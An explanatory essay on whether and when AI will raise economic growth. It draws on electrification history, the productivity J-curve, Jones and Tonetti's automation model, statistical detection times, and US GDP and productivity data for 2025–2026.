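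Factories gained little from electricity at first because their owners had designed them for steam. In the steam-powered factories that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes, an engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when most of the machines were idle. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

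American factories probably began to use electric motors in 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the later 1890s, manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to every machine.

Separate motors saved energy, but David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put more weight on the new factories that the motors made possible. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have a single story and lighter walls. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and change one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same ten years, TFP in manufacturing grew by more than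 5% a year, after three decades below 1%. Capital also became more productive. By Devine's figures, factory output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then recovered half of that loss by 1929.

Owners had a sound financial reason to keep their old factories. Suppose an old mill costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric mill with the same output would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year in interest and wear on the building and machines. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way and would choose electricity. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so keeping it saves $10,000 a year. Some older plants still had motors turning their shafts in the 1960s.

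If AI follows this pattern, an insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot will gain little until it redesigns how it handles claims, and new firms will benefit first. This would fit the economist Timothy Bresnahan's observation, cited in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), that firms that were highly digital from their founding were among the main users of earlier kinds of AI because they had less to reorganize.

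David and Wright attribute the boom of the 1920s to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. The timing of AI's gains could likewise depend on events unrelated to AI.

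Reorganization also explains a late boom better than it explains a slowdown. If companies had simply not yet worked out how to use computers, productivity should have kept growing at its old rate. For growth to fall, either the reorganizing itself was costly or something else slowed growth.

### Investment that statisticians do not count

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how adopting a new technology distorts measured productivity. A company that adopts one spends working hours on training and new procedures, and the national accounts mostly leave out the value those hours produce. Measured productivity therefore grows too slowly at first and too fast later, when the company benefits from what it has built. A graph of the error dips and then rises, a little like the letter J.

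Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For three years, five of them stop producing and train their colleagues to use AI. Each year that one worker spends training others lowers the firm's output by one unit that year and raises it by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Measured output | Value of retraining | Total | Measured growth | Growth of the total |
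|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96 | 5 | 101 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 97 | 5 | 102 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 0% | 0% |

Hours worked never change, so the two growth columns also show labor productivity growth. The firm seems to be in trouble in year 1 and booming in year 4, but most of the growth in year 4 comes from five people returning to their old jobs.

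The error in TFP is slightly different, because the workers' new skills are a kind of capital that statisticians also leave out:

amount by which TFP growth is too low ≈ increase in unmeasured investment − increase in income from unmeasured capital

with both increases as percentages of output. In year 1 this is 5 − 0, so measured TFP growth is 5 points too low. In year 4 it is −5 − 1, so measured growth is about 6 points too high. True TFP growth is zero throughout, since every gain comes from the investment in training.

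The example also shows that retraining lowers measured growth only while the amount of retraining is rising. In years 2 and 3 the firm is still retraining people, yet measured labor productivity grows at almost the right rate. After 1973, productivity growth was lower by roughly 1.3 percentage points a year for about 22 years. To cause that, unmeasured investment would have had to rise by an amount equal to about a quarter of the economy's output, so it could explain part of the slowdown but hardly all of it.

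Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level, once they count the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software. This large correction to the level of productivity does not by itself explain the slowdown, which is a change in growth. If spread evenly over 50 years, the correction would add about 0.3 points a year both before and after 2004, and growth would still have slowed. The estimate also depends on share prices. If investors value a company's software at more than it cost, the researchers treat the excess as evidence of know-how that the company built up alongside it. But investors may also pay more because the company has little competition or because they are too optimistic, and excessive optimism is a particular danger with AI.

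The best direct evidence for a J-curve in AI comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, before most companies had heard of generative AI. It found that manufacturers who adopted AI for production became less productive at first and did better later. Profitability also fell in the short run, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly in established firms.

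Accounting alone does not explain these losses. Unfinished goods piled up in the factories, and the adopters bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. The later gains are less certain, because only the early adopters that got through the initial losses grew faster on average. A company deciding whether to adopt AI cannot know whether it will get through them.

Losses of this kind may also be too small to notice in national figures. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little. Manufacturing produces about a tenth of US GDP. If the plants using AI accounted for 22.8% of manufacturing output and each produced 5% less, GDP would fall by only about 0.1%.

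### Output that statisticians miss

The J-curve concerns investment inside companies. A more common suspicion is that official statistics miss improvements in what people use, such as better phones and free online services. They surely miss some, but this could explain the slowdown only if the error became larger when growth fell, because a constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period.

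One reason it might have grown is that output is harder to measure in services and construction than in farming or manufacturing. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that the hard-to-measure industries grew from about 50% of private US output in 1947–1969 to about 60% in 1969–1990. Their measured productivity grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly than that of other industries, so the shift lowered total growth by only about 0.14 points a year (0.1 × 1.4), roughly an eighth of the slowdown Griliches wanted to explain.

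David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) found that correcting the official prices of computers and related products makes the measured slowdown in labor productivity after 2004 larger. Official prices had also missed a lot of progress in computer hardware before 2004, when the United States made more of its own hardware, so the correction raised the earlier growth rate by more. They also argue that services such as Facebook and Google searches mostly make people's free time more enjoyable. This benefits people, but it does not mean that businesses produce more per hour.

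Syverson (2017) calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, the US economy would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015, or over $9,000 per person. The available estimates of what people gained from the internet fell far short of that. Countries that made or used more IT also did not slow down more. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022) reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. Errors in measuring smartphones seem unlikely to have been equally large in all of them.

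Together, these studies suggest that mismeasurement is unlikely to explain most of the slowdown after 2004. They don't show that statisticians will measure AI well, but a large hidden boom from AI would require unmeasured gains to grow by at least 1% of GDP every year. The consumer surplus from AI that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated for 2024 was about 0.3% of GDP in total.

A 2026 opinion article in the Gulf Times, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, goes further and argues that AI may never raise measured growth. If two opposing law firms both use AI to find every possible precedent, neither gains an advantage and their clients are no better off. The same applies to competing advertisers. The article also cites a prediction in 2000 by the head of the technology company Cisco that the US economy would grow 5% a year.

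The point about competition is good and could apply to a lot of office work. But the article also claims that no wave of IT has measurably affected medium-term growth, which is hard to reconcile with 1995–2004, when IT accounted for half of a 3% growth rate.

### Other causes, and inventions that only keep growth steady

Some possible causes of the slowdowns have no direct connection to computers. Oil prices jumped in 1973, schooling levels rose more slowly, and companies invested little after the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis may have prolonged the second slowdown, but it can't have started it, because the slowdown began about four years earlier.

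The estimates by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel in the previous section show roughly how much of the slowdown such causes could explain. IT's contribution shrank after 2004 because companies were adding IT capital more slowly and IT producers were improving less quickly. This accounts for 0.86 points of the 1.5-point slowdown, so an explanation that leaves out computers would miss more than half of it.

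The economist Robert Gordon thinks IT was always likely to disappoint. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because electricity, cars, running water and modern medicine changed nearly every part of daily life. Many of these changes could happen only once. Travel, for example, sped up from the horse to the jet aircraft and has hardly become faster since. Computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and information processing, so the productivity boom they produced was brief.

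Gordon forecast that US output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. It has grown faster since 2019, but that is too short a period to refute a 25-year forecast. His argument would be weaker if AI could also build houses and care for the sick, rather than only improve office work.

The great inventions of the past may only have kept growth from falling below 2% a year. Jones suggests that AI might do the same, a view he calls pessimistic but possible.

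New inventions can raise income without raising the growth rate. Suppose older technologies add 2% to income this year, but their contribution shrinks by 3% of its size each year as their possibilities run out. After 35 years they add only 0.7% a year, and without new inventions income has risen by 54%. If new inventions fill the gap exactly, growth stays at 2% and income doubles. People are then about 30% richer than they would have been without the new inventions.

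Baily and colleagues have a similar worry about generative AI. Today's productivity growth already includes gains from earlier machine learning and other IT. If those gains are running out, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth.

### What slow growth can rule out

We would expect several years of slow growth after AI arrives whether its boom is late or never comes, so slow growth alone doesn't show that AI has failed. The table gives made-up probabilities for someone who starts out undecided between three possibilities and then observes five slow years.

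| Possibility | Probability at the start | Chance of five slow years if it is true | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises growth almost immediately | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| AI raises growth after a long delay | 33% | 90% | 46% |
| AI never raises growth | 33% | 95% | 49% |

Five years of slow productivity growth are strong evidence against an immediate boom, but they barely change the odds of a delayed boom relative to no boom. Twenty-five slow years would change those odds more. If the two were equally likely at first, and a delayed boom had only a 20% chance of taking that long, its probability would fall to about 17%.

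Without a time limit, people could use David's argument to excuse any amount of disappointing data. The historical lags do not set a very useful limit. Computers took about 25 to 35 years to have their strongest effect. The same lag would put AI's boom in 2037–2047 if counted from the image recognition breakthrough of 2012, or in 2047–2057 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as people adopted it, but once nearly everyone had one, productivity growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The compound microscope made research more productive, and Baily and colleagues call such tools "inventions of methods of invention".

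| If AI resembles | Effect on productivity growth | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The light bulb | Rises while AI spreads, then falls back | Growth fades first in the industries that adopted AI first |
| The dynamo | Rises late and stays higher for decades | Early adopters gain a second time after they reorganize |
| The microscope | Rises as discoveries reach the economy | More discoveries per researcher in fields that use AI |

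A microscope's effect on growth could also fade, but more slowly. By the estimate from Bloom and colleagues given earlier, 1% more research effort eventually yields about a third of 1% more technology. If AI doubled the productivity of all researchers once, technology would end up about 26% more advanced than it would have been otherwise, and growth would then return to its old rate. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive at an increasing pace.

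In their 2026 update, Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. The evidence of continuing improvement is strong. The price of a given amount of computing on a graphics chip fell by about 98% between 2007 and 2024, and the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Baily and colleagues also see the kind of follow-on invention a dynamo leads to in new products built on the models, such as agents that edit a programmer's files.

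Their evidence for the microscope is weaker. They cite a rise of about 50% in AI-related US patents soon after 2018, but the rise came before ChatGPT, and it measures research on AI rather than how much AI helps with research. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned on conference calls that AI is connected with their research, but these mentions don't show that AI has led to discoveries. Output per researcher in fields such as drug design would be a better test.

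Comparing industries could help test Jones's possibility that AI contributes a lot while total growth stays at 2%. If AI is offsetting a decline elsewhere, industries that use it heavily should still pull ahead of the others in productivity. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) suggests watching for this widening gap. It cautions that the industries most exposed to AI may have had different productivity trends anyway, so the change in the gap is more informative than its size.

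But this test could miss a technology that spreads evenly. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, so a simple comparison of fast and slow industries might have revealed little. They learned more by measuring how far each industry had electrified. Industries that had electrified more also made bigger gains in output per unit of capital, and the relationship became stronger during the decade. A similar study of AI would need data on how intensively each industry uses it, since a company that uses a chatbot once a month is unlikely to gain much.

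### Whether AI could shorten the lag

An AI system might be able to reorganize the office that adopts it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. In the faster of Jones's two scenarios, AI agents become virtual remote workers. Such agents could document how a company works, rewrite its software and train its staff. They might also require less reorganization, because a company that already manages remote employees could assign work to an AI agent in much the same way. If so, the lags for steam, electricity and computers would be a poor guide to the lag for AI.

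However, an agent could do only part of a reorganization. Baily and colleagues note that to get the most out of earlier AI, companies needed teams from several departments with access to data from the whole business. Managers who stand to lose staff or influence may resist even a good plan. Regulation, shortages of skilled people and high costs also slow adoption. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they competed in a well-known desert race in 2005.

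Suppose a reorganization takes ten years: four for design, programming and training, and six for negotiations, permits and replacing equipment. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole process still takes 6.4 years. The slow steps limit the pace of change, just as weak links limit output.

New companies could avoid some of these steps because they have nothing to reorganize, but they would still need time to grow. If companies built around AI start with 1% of an industry's sales and their share grows by 50% a year, they need almost ten years to reach half of the market. AI could therefore plausibly cut the lag from decades to about one decade. A boom within two or three years would require AI that works well in companies as they are now.

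## Which indicator would move first

Growth and capital's share of income may not respond to AI at the same time. In the main model that tracks both, growth can rise from 2% to 13% a year while the capital share barely moves. A burst of automation could instead move the capital share first.

The model comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I*, in which Jones and Tonetti measure automation's contribution to US growth and then simulate the future. Their numbers have changed with each draft. The figures below come from the March 29, 2026 version, except for those from the updated simulations that Jones presented in May.

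### What automation has added so far

In the model, firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and σ between tasks is 0.3. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity, such as better products. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. The 3.6 is a lower bound on the machines' lead, in percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate it by assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first.

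A baseline near zero is plausible because the official data already remove the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti think today's college graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

TFP does not rise immediately when a machine takes over a task. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, say $100, so at first it saves nothing. But if the machine improves 3.6% a year faster than the worker would have, after ten years it does the task for about $70 when a worker would still cost $100.

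This explains why stopping automation in 1950 would have reduced TFP growth so much. Capital's share would have shrunk to almost nothing, and the second term of the formula would have shrunk with it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this would have eliminated 87% of TFP growth up to 2023.

The 87% figure is sensitive to σ and to ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly firms automated. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that TFP had fallen. If firms automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the baseline could have been as high as 1.1% a year, and automation might have contributed little. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the "weak link" in their results.

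### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Some of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice for more tasks. Output rises and pays for more research. The tasks that still need people slow the loop down, and so does the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

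In one simulation, AI continues the past pattern of private business, while in the other, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (March) | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 (May) | 2.0% | 4.7% |
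| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 (March) | 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 (May) |

These are growth rates of income per person. In the May slides, growth in the slower simulation reaches 3.0% only in the last quarter of the century. The faster simulation is more sensitive to revisions. In March, its growth rate for 2040 was 9.6%.

The faster simulation is better read as showing that growth would reach 13% about 20 years after machines everywhere began to improve like computers, not as a forecast of dates. It begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, whereas US labor productivity has grown by only about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a less dramatic conclusion from Jones's work, but its title fits only the slower simulation, because growth in the faster one exceeds 7% after ten years.

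Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself. For the slower simulation, the measure is

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + capital's share / labor's share × 4.13)

The 1/3 reflects how hard ideas are to find. The 0.5 and 4.13 are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improves people and machines, respectively. With a capital share of 36%, Φ is about 0.95. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, here 19% a year, though the economy takes far more than a century to get there. If Φ is above 1, as in the faster simulation, where it is 2.06, income becomes infinite in finite time.

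The 36% looks like a mistake. The paper's formula for the long-run capital share gives 41% with the values the paper lists, including a σ of 0.3. It gives 36% if σ is 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor reports from the paper. With a 41% share, Φ would be about 1.14, and even the slower simulation would end in an explosion. This hardly matters for the next few decades, but it shows how limited the model is as a guide to the distant future.

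### Why capital's share hardly moves

Each simulation has three versions. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people always keep 3% of the tasks. In the baseline, people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

In the May slides, capital's share starts at about 38% in all three versions. After that, it depends only on how many tasks people still do, so the March paper's formula can show when the versions separate. The table uses the values listed in the paper and assumes that the full-automation version matches the one in which people keep 3% of tasks.

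| Tasks that people still do | Capital's share if machines eventually do everything | Baseline | If people always keep 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (the estimate for 2023) | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 6% | 43% | 42% | 40% |
| 3% | 50% | 41% | 0% |
| 1% | 78% | 41% | never happens |

Capital's share of income hardly changes while the share of work done by people falls by two thirds, because the effects of new automation and better machines nearly cancel until only the last few percent of tasks remain to be automated.

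In the faster simulation, growth is the first indicator to leave its past range, and by a wide margin. By 2040, income per person is 3.2 times what it would have been with steady growth. Working backward from that figure through the model's equations implies that people would still do roughly 7% of tasks. Growth would have risen to 13%, while capital's share would be within a point or two of its starting level.

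In the slower simulation, both indicators stay within their past ranges for at least 50 years. Growth of 2.5% would not stand out, since US labor productivity grew by about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973. Capital's share stays near its level of the early 2020s. The share also gives no earlier sign of whether machines will eventually do everything, because it differs between the possible futures only when few tasks remain.

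But the steady share is partly built into the model. Jones and Tonetti chose how quickly tasks become harder to automate to match capital's share between 1950 and 2023. It was between 33% and 42% in the four years they used. Everything in the lower rows of the table depends on the last few percent of tasks, and those data contain no information about them.

A burst of automation would reverse the order. Suppose capital receives $370 billion of an economy's $1,000 billion total income. Machines then become just cheap enough to take over tasks that cost $50 billion. If firms switch all of these tasks at once, capital's share jumps from 37% to 42%, but TFP does not change, because the machines cost as much as the workers did. If the machines then improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the switch initially adds 5% × 3.6, or 0.18 percentage points, to annual growth. An observer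 would see the jump in capital's share immediately but would probably never notice such a small change in growth.

### Would AI break the pattern?

Dominic Coey thinks the model contains little that is specific to AI. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responded to the January draft, which put output in 2040 only 4% above its trend and did not yet include the computer-industry simulation.

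In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing those would pay best. The model has no way for AI to improve itself faster than other technologies improve. It also assumes that ideas will remain as hard to find as they were before AI, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

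If each doubling of ideas required four times as much research instead of eight, the 1/3 in the formula for Φ would become 1/2. Even with a capital share of 36%, Φ would rise from about 0.95 to 1.4, and growth in the slower simulation would explode too.

Coey would also add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, and tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti have better answers to these two proposals. In their model, machines can already replace a worker completely within any task, so a digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks. If a doctor and an AI system diagnose a patient together, Jones and Tonetti can model their contributions as two smaller tasks.

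The computer-industry simulation partly addresses the remaining objection, since it lets machines improve far faster than they have in most of the economy. But it speeds up all machines equally and does not direct research at the bottlenecks, so its projected growth may still be too slow if AI can design robots for exactly the jobs that hold growth back. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

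Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten or helping a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would not show early signs of this change.

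Cutting the share of tasks not yet automated from 19% to 1% in five years would mean automating about 45% of the remaining tasks each year, compared with about 2% in the past. Robots would also have to be cheaper than the people they replace, and companies would have to build millions of them.

If Bayesian Investor is right about the pace, the forecast of very fast growth would be consistent with the model. Jones agrees that growth could accelerate but argues that this requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". They disagree mainly about when that will happen. The capital share would be a much better early indicator under Bayesian Investor's forecast than in either simulation, because the economy would reach the bottom rows of the table within a few years.

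### How long a change in growth takes to detect

Even if growth moves first, people might not recognize the change for years, because recessions, recoveries and other disturbances make growth vary a lot from year to year. A standard measure of this variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a year's growth from the average.

If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the average over n years has a standard error of 2/√n points. The standard error measures how far that average is likely to be from the true rate by chance. A common rule is to accept a change as real when the new average is at least two standard errors away from the old one. The number of years needed is therefore

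n = (2 × standard deviation / lasting rise in growth)²

For a lasting rise of 1 point, this gives (2 × 2 / 1)², or 16 years. For a rise of 5 points, it gives 0.64 years, so one year of data is enough.

The 2-point figure is a reasonable middle value. In BEA data, the standard deviation of annual real GDP growth is about 2.3 points since 1948 and about 1.5 points for the calmer period from 1985 to 2019.

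| Lasting rise in growth | Years needed if the standard deviation is 1.5 points | 2 points | 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | 64 | 85 |
| 1 point | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| 2 points | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that growth rises all at once and stays higher, that everyone knows when the rise began, and that one year's disturbance does not affect the next. It also assumes that the old average is known exactly, and it ignores data revisions. Most of these assumptions make detection look easier than it is. If economists had to estimate the old average from 40 years of data, a 1-point rise would take 27 years to detect instead of 16.

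Even under these favorable assumptions, 16 years gives only a 50% chance of detecting the rise, because random variation can keep the measured average below the threshold. An 80% chance would take about 33 years. For a 5-point rise, the chance is roughly 70% after one year and more than 90% after two.

A single fast year can also mislead. US real GDP grew by about 6% in 2021, after the pandemic recession. That would have passed a one-year test, even though the growth rate had not risen permanently. Waiting for a second or third year would avoid most such mistakes, and the delay would matter little if growth had really risen by 5 points.

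In the faster simulation, growth starts 2.7 percentage points above its old rate, a change that would take about three years to detect. In the slower one, growth is still only half a point higher in 2075, so for most of the century economists could not distinguish that future from one in which AI had no effect on growth.

### Why shares are hard to interpret

Capital's share of income varies less than growth, so a change in it is easier to see, though explaining the change is harder. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release. Anyone who treated a rising capital share as a sign of transformative AI would have concluded far too early that it had arrived.

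Shares also tend to stay where disturbances push them, whereas growth usually returns toward its average. If a merger wave raises capital's share by a point, the share may remain a point higher for decades. An analyst must therefore look at yearly changes to detect a new trend. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 1 point, and AI begins to add half a point a year. The same formula then gives (2 × 1 / 0.5)², or 16 years, which is no better than for a 1-point rise in growth, even though the share series looks smooth.

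AI's share of output will probably move before either of the other indicators, as adoption of electricity and spending on computers did. Changes in it are also easier to attribute. The share started near zero, so even a small increase stands out, and there is no need to rule out oil prices or housing as the cause. But a rise from 0.1% to 1% of GDP would show only that people are buying AI, not whether AI will replace most workers or become another useful industry.

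In the long run, all three indicators depend on σ and on whether automation is ever complete. If σ is above 1, even partial automation can produce explosive growth, as in Nordhaus's simulation, but if σ is below 1, only complete automation can, as in the earlier Y = AK example. AI's share of output could still fall in that case, since most of the income could go to scarce robots, energy or land while AI became cheap.

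In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, machines keep improving faster than people, and capital includes land.

| | Growth | AI's share of output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1, partial automation | Rises while machines take over tasks, then falls to the pace at which people improve | Rises as AI takes on new tasks, then falls as it gets cheaper | Can stay flat for decades, then falls toward zero |
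| σ below 1, complete automation | Rises slowly, then explodes unless land or energy limits it | Rises at first, then depends on whether AI or something else is scarce | Can stay flat for decades, then rises to 100% |
| σ above 1, partial automation | Accelerates as spending shifts to what machines do | Rises if AI improves faster than other machines | Rises toward 100% |
| σ above 1, complete automation | Accelerates, probably sooner | Rises if AI improves faster than other machines | Reaches 100% |

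## What the indicators show for the United States in 2025 and 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew quickly but within its past range, while labor's share of business output was the lowest since records began in 1947. Judged by growth, AI would appear to have changed little, while judged by shares it might appear to have changed a lot, but either conclusion depends on how much AI affected these figures.

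### Output and productivity

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months, and the annual rate assumes a full year at that pace. BEA's first estimate of the annual rate was 3.4%. Gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up incomes instead of spending and should equal GDP, grew at 4.4%, so the strong growth is probably not an error in the spending data.

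One strong quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The economist Menzie Chinn notes in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (2026) that a running estimate showed growth falling back to 2.9% in the last quarter of 2026.

Labor productivity looks similar. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Over the whole year it rose by 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9%, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. In the three quarters between, productivity grew at an annual rate of only about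 1.6%.

Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, revised up from 2.2% in December, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes growth as having strengthened after an unstable start to 2025. But if yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an increase of 0.8 points takes about 14 years to detect by the formula in the previous section, and fewer than seven have passed. The 2.3% average is also almost the same as the average since 1947.

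Total factor productivity (TFP) gives even less sign of a boom. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has it growing by 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The figure for 2021 would have passed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, but it came from the recovery after the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the growth of labor productivity in the last two years as follows:

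| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of labor productivity | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Contribution of TFP (points) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Contribution of more capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Contribution of workers' skills and experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Capital contributed less in 2025 despite a boom in data centers. Part of the reason may be that the 2025 estimate is preliminary. The agency distinguishes 90 kinds of capital for earlier years but only six for the latest year, so servers and delivery trucks both count as equipment. A dollar's worth of servers has to earn far more each year than a dollar's worth of trucks because servers lose their value faster. If servers are the fastest-growing kind of equipment, the preliminary method probably understates the growth of capital and overstates TFP.

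The detailed data end in 2024. That year, information processing equipment, which includes servers, contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital, down from 0.5 points in 2019. Software contributed about 0.8 points. Since capital receives roughly 40% of income in these data, the equipment added about 0.1 points to output growth, and software, most of it unrelated to generative AI, added about 0.3.

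### Building AI and using it

AI can add to GDP when companies build data centers and again when other businesses use AI to produce more. The third quarter of 2026 offers good evidence of the first effect. Brown attributes the upward revision of GDP to AI construction, software and consumer spending. Niu Zhanlin (2026) reports in *US Third-Quarter GDP Growth Sharply Revised Up to 4.3%*, a Chinese news report, that business investment in equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% and investment in intellectual property, such as software and research, grew at 13.6%. Software supplied about 65% of the increase in intellectual property investment.

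Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so these figures imply that equipment added about 1.1 points to GDP growth and software about 0.5. The total of 1.6 points is a rough upper limit on the contribution from AI investment, because it includes trucks, aircraft and ordinary office software and ignores imports. If 70% of the additional equipment came from abroad, the total would be about 0.8 points.

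Imports do not themselves reduce GDP. If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan and pays an American electrician $20,000 to install it, investment rises by $1,020,000. Statisticians then subtract the $1 million import because the server was made abroad, and GDP rises by $20,000. An analyst who counted only the investment would overstate the project's contribution to GDP by a factor of about 50.

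According to Niu, net exports subtracted 3.21 percentage points from GDP growth in the third quarter. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 5.8%, adding about 5 points to GDP growth. Government spending and additions to inventories must therefore have added about 2.5 points more. Some of the imported equipment may have been in warehouses, where it raised both inventories and imports, with no net effect on GDP.

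Economists on the Federal Reserve's staff estimated AI's contribution to growth from related categories of spending. Soto and colleagues added up investment in software, data center buildings, power facilities, and computers with their accessories. For each category, the main part of their formula is

contribution ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth during the quarter

Multiplying quarterly growth by four gives roughly the annual rate, ignoring a small correction for compounding. If computer investment is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, it contributes about 1% × 4 × 10%, or 0.4 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth.

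Soto and colleagues then subtracted imports of computers and parts and added exports. They wanted to leave out computers that households buy, but the trade data do not separate these from servers. They therefore reduced the weight of imports to

capital goods imports / (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

and treated exports in the same way. If the country imports $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, computer imports get 60% of their full weight.

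This adjustment probably makes AI's contribution look too large. Consumer goods include clothes and toys, so the 60% is a poor guide to who buys imported computers. Suppose computer imports are 0.9% of GDP and also grow by 10%. Counting them at 60% of their weight subtracts about 0.22 points and leaves a net contribution of 0.18. If businesses bought 95% of the imported computers, the subtraction would be 0.34 points and the net contribution 0.06.

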